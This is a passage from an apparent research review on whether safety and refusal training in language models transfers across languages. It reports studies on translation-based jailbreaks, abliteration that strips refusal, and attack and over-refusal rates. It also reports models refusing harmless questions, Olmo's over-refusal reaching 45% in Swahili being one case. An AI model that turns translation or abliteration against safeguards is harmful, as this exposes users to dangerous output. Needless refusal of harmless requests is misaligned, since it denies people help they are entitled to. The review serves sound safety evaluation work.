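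A second forest, the control, received no grammatical features, only script, two levels of language family, region and the size of the language's Wikipedia. It reached 0.62. With only 24 languages, the difference between the forests could easily be due to chance (the 95% interval ran from −0.11 to 0.41). When Harmsen and colleagues chose each forest's settings without using the hidden languages, the difference almost disappeared (0.580 for grammar and 0.571 for the control). The control's inputs also carry some grammatical information, since related languages tend to have similar grammar.

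Much of the forest's success may come from recognizing individual languages. When only one language of a pair was held out, the other still appeared in the training data, so the forest could learn, for example, that English is usually a helpful source. When both were held out, the correlation fell to about 0.41. Harmsen and colleagues also randomly shuffled the WALS features among the languages while leaving Grambank's in place. The correlation then averaged 0.75, which was higher than with the correct WALS features but lower than the 0.78 achieved with Grambank alone, the best result.

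Ordinary distances performed much worse. A linear model with six URIEL distances reached a correlation of 0.095, no better than chance. Overlap in short letter sequences was the best of the simple measures, with a correlation of 0.225.

Harmsen and colleagues also ran regressions closer to the equation above. Typological distance and difference in script each correlated with transfer on its own (0.27 and 0.33). When they entered both into a regression with genetic and geographic distance, script remained statistically significant but typological distance did not. That regression had no measure of the amount of data, while a separate one included Wikipedia size but not typological distance. In the second regression, the amount of text in the source language and difference in script had the largest effects, and the amount of text in the target language had little effect. But it explained only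 12% of the variation and failed to predict transfer for languages that weren't used to fit it.

Once these factors were adjusted for, English fell from the best source language to ninth or tenth, and Marathi and Filipino rose to the top. The new order is unreliable because different languages came first in repeated runs. The fall of English was more consistent, which suggests that much of its apparent strength as a source comes from the quantity of English text. The sample is also unusual in lacking Spanish and German, which were missing from Grambank.

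### Examples in the prompt

In the studies of tagging and inference, researchers fine-tuned a model, which changes its parameters. In in-context learning, the parameters stay fixed and the model infers the task from a few worked examples in the prompt. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) put four examples in one language before a question in another. They tested six models with up to 4 billion parameters on seven tasks in 18 languages, and the questions and examples had the same content in every language.

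The best examples were in the language of the question in only about 24% of cases. Four kinds of URIEL similarity, including syntactic similarity, had no consistent relationship with performance. Philippy and colleagues found a considerably stronger relationship with CKA, which measures how similarly a model represents matching sentences in two languages, but the strength of that relationship varied between models and tasks.

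These correlations use the score on each question language, not the transfer loss. A model that knows little Swahili will do badly on Swahili questions whatever language the examples are in, and the distance between two languages can't account for that. CKA partly can, because it tends to be higher for languages that the model has learned well. Its advantage over linguistic similarity may therefore reflect resource level as well as closeness between languages. If distance reduces transfer by making representations less alike, a regression that controlled for CKA would remove part of the effect of distance that the researcher wants to measure.

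A similar problem affects the finding that strong target languages are weak sources (a correlation of −0.93). Philippy and colleagues rated each source language by averaging the scores of all the other languages when the examples were in that language. Suppose a model scores 80 on English and 50 on both Thai and Bengali, whatever language the examples are in. English then gets a source rating of 50, the average of Thai and Bengali, while Thai gets 65, the average of English and Bengali. English looks like a worse source even though the language of the examples had no effect on the scores.

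Safety training changes a model's parameters, so it is more comparable to fine-tuning than to prompting. Still, the prompting results are a reason not to assume that a distance effect in one form of transfer will appear in another.

### Grammar probes and steering

Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, looked for the effect of distance inside a single multilingual model, XGLM-1.7B. For each of 17 languages, he trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to distinguish sentences with correct subject-verb agreement from otherwise identical ones with an agreement error. He then applied each probe to every other language. Accuracy fell as syntactic distance grew, with a correlation of −0.66 over the 272 ordered language pairs.

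But the probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic did no better than guessing even in their own language, so they had learned nothing that could transfer. These were also four of the five languages furthest from the rest of the sample. Without them, the correlation was −0.47, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.18, and distance explained half as much of the variation. Removing them also narrows the range of distances, which by itself tends to weaken a correlation. Rahbar concludes that this sample can't show how much of the original relationship came from the failed probes.

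The same problem could occur in research on refusal. If a model barely understands a language, a researcher may find no usable sign of refusal in that language and wrongly conclude that typological distance prevented refusal from transferring.

Rahbar then tested whether the model could use the agreement information across languages. He took the direction that a probe had learned from activations in one language and added it to the model's activations while it read another, a method known as steering. For all 17 source languages, this strengthened the model's preference for grammatical sentences more, on average, than adding a random direction of the same size.

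This benefit seemed to decline with distance (a correlation of −0.22), but the decline was not distinguishable from chance when Rahbar used a test that treats the 17 languages as the units (*p* = 0.155). Counting the 272 language pairs as separate observations gives *p* = 0.0006, but the pairs aren't independent, because each language appears in 32 of them and one unusual language can affect all 32. The decline in probe accuracy was clearly significant under the same test, so the evidence for a decline with distance is stronger for probes than for steering.

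### How much distance explains

Ordinary language skills tend to transfer less well between structurally different languages. The correlation is moderate at best and depends on the task, ranging from −0.16 for inference to −0.66 for grammar probes, with no consistent relationship for examples in a prompt. It remains unclear how large the effect of distance is after accounting for other causes. Rice, Harmsen, Philippy, Rahbar, Zhou and their colleagues each control for some of the alternatives, but none includes syntactic distance, pretraining data and script in a single regression. A large transfer loss in a distant language is therefore weak evidence that distance caused it, particularly if the language also has little pretraining text.

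## How far safety training in one language reaches the others

To test whether refusal transfers across languages, researchers can train a model in one language and test it in others, as they do for tagging. Few have done so, and those who have usually group the test languages by resource level instead of measuring their distance from the training language.

### Toxic text and harmful requests

Two early studies suggested different answers to how far safety training transfers between languages. In 2024, Li and colleagues trained models with DPO on only English preference pairs, and the models then wrote less toxic text in many other languages. The researchers could predict how much toxicity fell from bilingual sentence retrieval, which tests how often a model's vector for a sentence is closest to the vector of its translation. Retrieval doesn't directly measure typological distance or resource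 level, though both probably affect it.

In 2024, Shen and colleagues compared languages by resource level, not grammar, and found that alignment training helped high-resource languages most. They also found, as Lemofouet and colleagues report, that models follow instructions less reliably in languages with less text.

Both results can be right, because avoiding toxic text and refusing a request are different tasks. In a toxicity test, the model continues a prompt, and a classifier scores the continuation for content such as insults and threats. DPO can lower that score by making hostile words less probable. If pretraining has linked an English insult to its equivalents in other languages, the same change to the parameters can suppress all of them.

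A refusal depends on the meaning of the whole request, which may be harmful even if every word in it is polite. Poor command of a language also affects toxicity and refusal scores differently. A model's garbled continuations are seldom toxic, so it looks safe, but it may still give a usable answer to a harmful request it only half understands.

Safety training can even improve refusal while making toxicity worse. When Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Apertus-8B on refusals and helpful answers in 44 languages, its attack success rate fell from 10.3% to 3.0%, but its score on a multilingual toxicity test rose from 4.7 to 11.7. For Llama-3.1-8B, attack success fell from 15.9% to 1.7% and toxicity rose from 4.4 to 6.7. Good transfer in a toxicity experiment is therefore weak evidence that refusal will transfer.

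### Refusal training in English only

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani tested refusal directly in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They started from two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in which other developers had already disabled refusal through abliteration. This method computes the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, then removes that direction from the model's computations. The abliterated models gave unsafe answers to most of the harmful requests.

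They then used DPO to teach the models to refuse again. Their dataset, RefusEU, has 2,889 training pairs in each of twelve European languages. Each pair has a refusal as the chosen answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one. The table shows attack success rates on 1,400 separate test requests per language. The high-resource group contains English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the low-resource group contains Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

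| Training data | 8B: high-resource | 8B: low-resource | 70B: high-resource | 70B: low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals disabled) | 59.77% | 58.99% | 67.17% | 68.69% |
| English only | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
| Every language except English | 1.36% | 2.89% | 1.17% | 2.86% |
| All twelve languages | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |

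Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is insufficient. Their 70B results support this, since adding the other languages cut the low-resource rate from 9.06% to 0.77%. But on the 8B model, English-only training did better in the low-resource languages than training on all twelve. They write that the twelve-language data gave the lowest rates on both models, but on the 8B model it averaged 3.52% over all languages, against 2.52% for English-only training.

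The twelve-language set is also twelve times as large as the English one. Some of its advantage on the 70B model could come from the extra examples, whatever their language. Training on 34,668 English pairs would help separate the effect of more data from the effect of more languages.

Slovenian on the 70B model had the highest rate of unsafe answers after English-only training, but even there the rate fell by nearly three quarters, from 73.29% to 19.80%. Some of this improvement may be recovery rather than transfer, because Llama had learned to refuse in these languages before abliteration, and a little English training may have reactivated what was left of that. A model with no earlier safety training might benefit less.

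Krasnodębska and colleagues grouped the languages by resource level and did not test typological distance. Their results for Czech and Slovak offer a rough check on its role, because the two languages have very similar grammar. After English-only training, the 70B model gave unsafe answers to 3.19% of Czech requests and 13.54% of Slovak ones, although the two rates were within about two points of each other before training. Grammatical distance from English can hardly explain this difference. It may arise because Czech has more text online than Slovak, but the gap on the 8B model was only about one point.

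Differences of a few points may also be noise. When Krasnodębska and colleagues left English out of the 70B model's training data, the rate for Polish rose from 0.55% to 8.25%, even though the Polish examples stayed in.

When the 8B model was trained on a single language, English gave the lowest rates across the test languages and French also did well, while Latvian and Lithuanian gave the highest. Models trained on other languages also tended to do worst when tested in Latvian and Lithuanian. Closely related pairs, such as Polish and Czech or Spanish and Portuguese, had similar rates whatever the training language. Relatedness may therefore matter, but the languages in each pair also have roughly comparable amounts of text.

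Neuwinger and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages, to test a published Llama-3.1-8B model trained on RefusEU. Of the nine, only Italian is in RefusEU, yet the average rate of harmful responses across them was 0.0%, down from 3.3% for the original Llama. Refusal seems to have transferred to Chinese, Thai and Swahili. But the model may also refuse harmless requests, because every RefusEU pair rewards a refusal, and the test contains no harmless requests that would reveal this.

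*Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* describes a small experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Al Sahili fine-tuned the model on about 1,000 safety examples and tested it in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi. The scores are the average share of safe answers on StrongREJECT and JBB, two sets of harmful requests.

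| Fine-tuning data | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English only | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated requests, English reasoning | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated requests and reasoning | 82.6% | 84.2% |

English-only training achieved about two thirds of the best improvement on each test. Translating the reasoning as well as the requests added at most two points. The version trained on translated reasoning often did better in English too, which suggests that part of the benefit came from training on the same content in several wordings. This evidence is weak because it comes from one small model and an automated judge. Al Sahili also did not test whether typological distance or resource level predicts transfer.

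### Training in 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues trained on far more data. They built their dataset, MSafeTemp, by turning harmful English requests into templates, translating the templates and filling them with harmful or harmless terms. They trained on 44 languages and tested on 60, using requests from a separate source for the tests.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning. About 10% of the training signal came from refusals of harmful requests, 16% from helpful answers to harmless requests that looked similar, and the rest from general instructions. Many of the harmless requests were short "write" or "explain" tasks. Without them, almost all the short tasks in the safety data would have been paired with refusals, and the model could have learned to refuse any short task.

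They then used DPO on the model's own answers, sampling several for each prompt and having a judge label them. A harmful request produced a training pair only if the model refused in some answers and complied in others, which was rare after fine-tuning. As a result, 91% of the 58,272 pairs for Apertus taught the model to prefer a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal.

The table shows each model's results before training, after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. Attack success and over-refusal are averages over many languages. The mathematics test is GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

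| Model | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced attack success in three of the four models, and DPO then lowered over-refusal in all of them. Two other judges agreed on the direction of the main changes but agreed only moderately with the first judge about which answers were unsafe.

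Mathematics scores fell by 7 to 16 points, but the safety data may not be the main cause. Neuwinger and colleagues also trained several base models, which had only been pretrained, on the safety data without the general instructions. The mathematics score rose for Olmo (75.4 to 80.8) and hardly changed for Llama (56.0 to 56.3) or Apertus-v1.5 (67.6 to 66.8). With the general instructions added, Apertus-v1.5 scored only 58.0. They suspect that the quality of the general instructions caused the drop. These results mostly fit that explanation, although the original Apertus lost five points when trained on the safety data alone.

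Sixteen of the 60 test languages were missing from the training data. After both stages, average attack success rates in those languages were close to the rates in the languages the models had trained on.

| Model | Training languages: before → after | Other languages: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

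This is good evidence that refusal transfers, but not that it transfers from English alone, since the models were trained on 44 languages. Many of the languages left out of training also have a close relative among the 44. Neuwinger and colleagues compared languages that were in the training data with those that weren't. They did not test whether distance predicts transfer, but their results for individual languages allow a rough check.

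| Language not in training | Relatives in training | Apertus | Llama | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnian | Croatian, Serbian | 10.1% → 0.9% | 20.1% → 1.7% | 31.0% → 1.5% |
| Urdu | Hindi | 7.6% → 1.3% | 22.8% → 1.5% | 25.8% → 5.2% |
| Basque | None | 13.7% → 1.7% | 29.2% → 1.5% | 15.0% → 4.0% |
| Georgian | None | 13.7% → 1.3% | 21.3% → 2.2% | 6.3% → 1.9% |
| Zulu | Swahili | 12.4% → 9.7% | 26.9% → 6.4% | 16.7% → 3.2% |
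| Hausa | Arabic, Amharic (distant) | 11.1% → 6.9% | 8.7% → 3.6% | 19.4% → 6.0% |

Llama was slightly safer in Basque, which has no known relatives, than in Bosnian, which is nearly identical to two of the training languages. Both Llama and Apertus did much worse in Zulu than in Basque, even though Zulu is related to Swahili. Without Zulu and Hausa, Apertus's average for the languages left out of training would be 1.4% instead of 2.3%, close to the 1.1% for the training languages. A shortage of text in Zulu and Hausa seems a more likely explanation than their distance from the training languages, but six languages are too few to be sure.

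Safety training in a language doesn't guarantee that a model becomes safer in it either. Amharic was one of the 44 training languages, but the success rate of Amharic attacks on Olmo rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Before training, Olmo may have written Amharic too poorly to give harmful answers, in which case the training improved its Amharic more than its refusals.

The side effects in Olmo were also uneven across languages. Over-refusal hardly changed in English, going from 10.3% to 10.1%, but it rose from 0.3% to 45.1% in Swahili, from 0.4% to 43.6% in Estonian and from 4.4% to 28.8% in Japanese. Most of the new refusals after supervised fine-tuning were partial or hedged answers, not outright refusals, but they still gave users worse answers to harmless questions than before.

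### Training for consistency across languages

Some researchers train directly for consistency between languages instead of relying on transfer. Bu and colleagues (2026) add a multilingual consistency loss to safety training. As Lemofouet and colleagues describe it, the loss makes a model's vectors for different languages point in similar directions, and it needs no example answers in the target languages. A simple objective of this kind works as follows:

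1. The developer takes a harmful request and a refusal in English, then translates only the request, for example into Thai and Swahili.
2. The model reads all three versions, and the training program records an internal vector for each.
3. The ordinary safety loss measures how improbable the model finds the English refusal.
4. The consistency loss measures how far apart the directions of the three vectors are.
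5. The training program adds the two losses and changes the parameters to reduce the sum.

The combined objective could be:

loss = safety loss + *λ* · (1 − average cosine similarity)

The number *λ* sets the weight of the consistency loss. Suppose the cosine similarity is 0.9 for English and Thai, 0.4 for English and Swahili, and 0.5 for Thai and Swahili. The average is 0.6, so the consistency loss is 0.4, and most of it comes from the two pairs that include Swahili. Training then moves the Swahili vector towards the other two. If the model's later layers use this vector's direction to determine whether it refuses, the English refusal should carry over to Swahili.

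The method can't work if the model fails to extract the meaning of the Swahili request. The consistency loss could also fall for the wrong reason, if training pushed harmful and harmless Swahili requests towards the same direction. Researchers would need to check for over-refusal to rule this out. Lemofouet and colleagues report that the method improved generalization across languages and tasks, but they don't relate the gains to distance or resource level.

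*MPO* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues, compares the probabilities of answers rather than vectors. For each request, the method calculates how much more likely the model is to give a safe answer than an unsafe one, both in its dominant language and in a target language. It then trains the model to make the gap in the target language match the gap in the dominant one.

For example, suppose the average log-probability per token in English is −0.5 for the safe answer and −1.7 for the unsafe one, a gap of 1.2. If the Swahili values are −1.4 and −1.6, the gap is only 0.2, and training pushes it toward 1.2. Averaging per token matters because unsafe answers are often longer. Each extra token lowers an answer's total probability, so comparing totals would make the model's preference for the safe answer look stronger than it is.

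The dominant language doesn't have to be English. Zhao and colleagues found that Chinese was a better target than English for Qwen2.5, which is strong in both. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that distance from English determines how well safety transfers, but fits the idea that the languages with the most training data make the best sources. They also report that MPO did better than earlier methods that align representations or copy behaviour from the dominant language.

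Neuwinger and colleagues tested the published MPO version of Llama-3.1-8B on MultiJail and found no improvement. It gave unsafe answers to 3.9% of the non-English prompts, compared with 3.3% for the original Llama. This doesn't refute the earlier MPO result, because Llama's 3.3% rate left little room for improvement and their judge was not the one used in earlier MultiJail studies.

Training a model on a stronger model's refusals can also make it easier to jailbreak. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who trained smaller open models on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini. Unfiltered answers increased jailbreak success by up to 16.6 points because o1-mini's refusals of borderline requests were ambiguous. Filtering out these refusals made the increase smaller.

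### What safety training costs in each language

A model can be equally safe in two languages and still give worse answers to harmless questions in one of them. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tried to measure how much helpfulness models lose from safety training itself. They compared four large open models with abliterated versions of each. If a model is bad at Thai, both versions should be bad at it, so the comparison removes most of the effect of general language ability.

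The test questions were harmless but looked suspicious, such as how to "kill" a computer process. GPT-5-mini judged which version's answer was more helpful. The safety cost in a language is the share of comparisons that the abliterated version wins, adjusted for ties and narrow wins. At 50%, neither version is more helpful on balance.

The table gives, in percentage points, the cost in English and the difference from English for each of the other five main languages. Each value is an average over three sets of 100 questions.

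| Language | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (cost) | 50.1% | 28.4% | 17.5% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | −6.0 | +5.6 | +16.1 | −1.8 |
| Vietnamese | +1.8 | +11.6 | +20.1 | −10.4 |
| Arabic | +4.6 | +12.9 | +19.3 | −13.3 |
| Korean | +3.8 | +12.2 | +20.1 | −13.6 |
| Thai | −1.2 | +12.5 | +21.1 | −12.4 |

Yoon and colleagues write that non-English users consistently lose more helpfulness, but this is clear only for Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3. On Qwen3, English users lose the most. The researchers attribute this to safety mechanisms that often fail to engage in other languages, so users of those languages lose less helpfulness but also get less protection. The loss is largest in Thai on Gemma-3 and in Arabic on Qwen2.5, although the gaps between the top four languages are too small to rank them with confidence. Chinese has the smallest loss of the five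 on both models.

"Cost" is a slightly misleading name for these numbers. On Gemma-3, the cost in Thai is about 39%, which means the judge still preferred the safety-trained version more often than the abliterated one, but by a smaller margin than in English.

Abliteration can also damage a model in ways unrelated to refusal. To check this, Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison with ordinary questions that shouldn't trigger a refusal. The average difference from English fell from 19.3 to 6.2 points on Gemma-3, and from 10.9 to −0.1 on Qwen2.5. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from how the models handle suspicious-looking questions. Restricting the comparison to answers of similar length left about 70% of the difference.

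Outright refusals explain much of the loss of helpfulness on the hardest collection of harmless questions, where safety-trained Gemma-3 refused 22% of questions in English, 37% in Chinese and 53% in Vietnamese. Refusals explain less of the loss in the other two collections, where the safety-trained versions often answered but gave fewer practical steps or less detail.

Yoon and colleagues also describe a "double penalty" of weaker protection and greater drawbacks in most non-English languages. On Gemma-3, there is little evidence of weaker protection. They define protection as the drop in unsafe answers from the abliterated version to the safety-trained one. This drop is 78.4 points in English and between 76.2 and 79.1 in the other languages. With 315 test prompts per language, a two-point difference is about six answers.

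The paper groups the languages by resource level and does not test typological distance. It reports that the gap from English generally grows as resources shrink, but it measures the gap as an absolute value, so a language that loses much less than English counts the same as one that loses much more. Additional results for French and Ukrainian don't fit a simple effect of distance or resources. On Llama-3.3, French loses 10.3 points more than English, a larger difference than in any of the five main languages, although French is closer to English than any of them and has plenty of text. Ukrainian has the largest difference on Gemma-3, at 27.2 points, although it has the same basic word order as English.

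The Thai results for Llama-3.3 suggest another explanation. Thai is the only one of the five main languages that Meta officially supports for this model, and Yoon and colleagues suspect that Meta's targeted training made the model safer in Thai. Llama-3.3 gave unsafe answers to 8.9% of harmful prompts in Thai, close to the 7.9% in English, while the rates in the other four languages were between 12.7% and 16.2%. The cost in Thai was also slightly lower than in English. Chinese has far more text than Thai, but the model gave unsafe answers more often in Chinese.

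To avoid relying on abliteration, Yoon and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen3-8B from the base model. Both received 60,000 instructions spread evenly over the languages. One then received 20,000 more of the same kind, and the other 20,000 English safety examples. The loss of helpfulness from English safety training was 57.9% in English and between 39.5% and 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, so it stayed largely in English. The comparison is imperfect because the version with safety training was also trained on fewer non-English instructions. But the losses in the four other languages were within about four points of each other, even though these languages differ a good deal in grammar and in how much text is available.

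## Refusal of translated requests, and what predicts it

In the training experiments, researchers knew which languages the safety data covered. They don't know this for most models that people use, so they test those models by translating harmful requests and comparing the answers across languages.

### From GPT-4 to recent models

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages and sent them to GPT-4. The attack success rate rose from under 1% to 79%, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). The 79% counts a request as successful if a translation into any of the low-resource languages worked, so the rate in a single language was lower. In high-resource languages, the attack success rate stayed below 15%, according to Lemofouet and colleagues.

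Deng and colleagues introduced the MultiJail prompts in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). They found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to produce harmful content, even when users weren't trying to get round the safeguards. The gap also depended on the topic. ChatGPT did especially badly on Bengali prompts about weapons and Thai prompts about substance abuse.

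*All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced XSafety, reports that all four models tested were less safe outside English, and least safe in Bengali, Hindi and Japanese. Wang and colleagues describe these three as very low-resource languages in the models' pretraining data, but Japanese is well represented in Common Crawl. All three also put the verb at the end of the sentence, which none of XSafety's other seven languages regularly does in main clauses. The early results therefore fit an explanation based on grammar as well as one based on a shortage of text.

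Some recent models show no gap on plain requests. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares 14 models' safety scores on 670 English prompts with their scores on 2,680 prompts in four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 on the English set to 0.53 on the multilingual set. Because a quarter of the multilingual set is English, the model's average in the other three languages must have been about 0.49. The mean drop for the 12 models without perfect scores was only 0.03, or about 0.04 with the English prompts excluded, and two DeepSeek models scored slightly higher on the multilingual set.

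The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, still warns in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can degrade outside English, particularly in lower-resource languages and in prompts that mix languages. Older models can have large gaps between languages. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), the attack success rate for GPT-4o mini was 18% in English and 41% in Yoruba, but the rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 7 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English.

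### One model, several different gaps

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on 75 HarmBench requests in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in the 375 attempts in other languages (9.3%). Unsafe answer rates were similar across the five languages, ranging from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. Most unsafe answers came from requests that include a passage of background text, with 24 in 125 attempts, compared with 11 in 250 for self-contained requests.

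This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0013), although the test treats the 375 answers as independent when they come from the same 75 requests. The true English rate could be as high as about 5%, since 75 prompts are too few to show that it is zero. Gaikwad suggests that two more years of multilingual safety training explain why 9.3% is far below the 79% for GPT-4. But the two tests used different models, prompts and judges, and the 79% counts success in any of several languages.

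Other tests of the same model give quite different results. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models in ten languages on HarmBench and AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports refusal rates on the unsafe prompts of XSTest, which also contains harmless prompts. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

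| Test | What it counts | English | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaikwad, HarmBench (self-contained requests) | Unsafe answers | 0% | – | 8% | 4% |
| Atil and colleagues, HarmBench | Unsafe answers | 6.0% | 46.5% | 54.0% | 45.0% |
| Atil and colleagues, AdvBench | Unsafe answers | 1.7% | 27.9% | 51.9% | 34.8% |
| *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, XSTest | Answers other than refusals | 2.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% | – |

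The two HarmBench tests drew on the same collection of requests, yet the share of Bengali answers judged unsafe was 8% in Gaikwad's test and 54% in the test by Atil and colleagues. Gaikwad's sample of 50 is small, but its 95% interval reaches only 18.8%, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. The judge is a likely cause. Gaikwad used a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard and had no native speakers check its labels. Atil and colleagues used GPT-4o and had native speakers label samples in nine of the ten languages. A small judge that missed most unsafe Bengali answers would produce such a gap, although the translations could also have contributed.

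The XSTest row isn't quite comparable with the others, since an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. Even so, Turkish ranks above Bengali on XSTest but below it on the other tests. A second model in the XSTest comparison refused unsafe prompts about equally often in every language, but its over-refusal rate was 6.4% in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other 11 languages.

These differences make it risky to compare one language's rate in one paper with another language's rate in a different paper. Comparing languages within a study is safer because the models, prompts and judge stay the same.

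### Counting only the requests refused in English

An attack success rate in another language includes requests that the model would also have answered in English. To separate the effect of translation, Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, measured the bypass rate, which is the share of requests answered safely in English that received an unsafe answer after translation. Ten widely used models had mean bypass rates ranging from 21.9% to 44.4% across 78 low-resource languages.

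Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in English and answers 90 safely and 10 unsafely. After translation into language L, 27 of the 90 and 8 of the 10 get unsafe answers. The bypass rate is 27/90, or 30%. The overall attack success rate rises from 10% to 35%, a gap of 25 points. This gap is the net change in unsafe answers, so it subtracts the two requests that became safe in L. The bypass rate ignores those two because it measures how often translation would help someone whose request the model had declined in English.

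The bypass rate can be above zero even if a model is equally safe in both languages. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a borderline request may get a refusal on one attempt and an unsafe answer on the next. Suppose the model always refuses 80 of the 100 requests and has a 50% chance of giving an unsafe answer to each of the other 20, whatever the language. On average, 90 requests get safe answers in English, including 10 of those 20. About 5 of those 10 then get unsafe answers in L, so the bypass rate is 5/90, or 5.6%, although translation made no difference.

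Asking in English twice reveals these chance flips, since about 5 of the 90 requests would get unsafe answers the second time. If the same thing happened in the earlier example, only 22 of the 27 failures, or 24% of the 90 requests, would be attributable to translation. A researcher could instead reduce the error, but not remove it, by keeping only the requests with two safe English answers. About 5 borderline requests would still pass both times, giving a bypass rate of 2.5/85, or 2.9%.

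Researchers can also make a model choose its most probable word every time. That removes most of the randomness, but translating a request still changes its wording, and rewording can change a borderline answer even in English. An English paraphrase is therefore a stricter control than repeating the original English request.

Flips appear to be more common in some languages than others. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected ten answers to every MultiJail prompt in ten languages from 61 configurations of closed models, counting different sampling settings of the same model separately. English had the fewest borderline prompts, and low-resource languages had more. They also simulated answers that depended on a single underlying safety trait. Their analysis attributed 24% of the variation to that trait with one answer per prompt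 and 73% with ten. A study that collects only one answer per prompt can therefore mistake a lot of noise for differences between languages or models.

Bypass rates are also a poor way to rank models, because they leave out requests that already got unsafe answers in English. Suppose 60 of 100 requests are blatantly harmful and 40 are subtle. In English, model A refuses all 100, while model B refuses the 60 blatant ones and gives unsafe answers to the 40 subtle ones. In L, both models refuse the blatant requests and give unsafe answers to the same 30 subtle ones. A's bypass rate is 30% and B's is 0%, even though B is less safe in English and no safer in L.

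Migone's results show this instability in practice. Migone used the same answers to calculate the rate in three ways that were supposed to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method.

### Grammar, script and the amount of text

Atil and colleagues tested ten languages that allow several useful comparisons. The table averages their results for harmful requests made without a jailbreak method. The open models are two versions each of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and the closed models are GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

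| Language | Resource level | Latin script | Verb before object | Open models, HarmBench | Open models, AdvBench | Closed models, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | High | Yes | Yes | 8.3% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Spanish | High | Yes | Yes | 8.4% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| German | High | Yes | Mixed | 12.3% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Chinese | High | No | Yes | 10.8% | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| Arabic | Medium | No | Yes | 13.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
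| Korean | Medium | No | No | 23.3% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Turkish | Medium | Yes | No | 28.4% | 12.6% | 5.5% |
| Swahili | Low | Yes | Yes | 33.6% | 34.4% | 5.8% |
| Bengali | Low | No | No | 38.0% | 25.0% | 4.8% |
| Telugu | Low | No | No | 45.6% | 34.5% | 3.3% |

For the open models, every medium-resource language has a higher rate than every high-resource one on both sets of prompts, and every low-resource language is higher still. Script is a much worse predictor than resource level. Turkish and Swahili use the Latin alphabet but have higher rates than Arabic and Chinese, which don't. The closed models' rates vary little between languages.

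Word order may still have some effect. In the medium-resource group, the two languages that put the object before the verb have clearly higher rates of unsafe answers than Arabic, which doesn't obviously have more text than they do. In the low-resource group, the same pattern appears on HarmBench but not on AdvBench, where Swahili's rate is about as high as Telugu's and higher than Bengali's. Much of the difference between the benchmarks comes from Qwen2.5-7B, whose Swahili rate is 17% on HarmBench and 36% on AdvBench. Atil and colleagues don't count irrelevant or unintelligible answers as unsafe, so a model that failed to follow the Swahili requests would appear safer.

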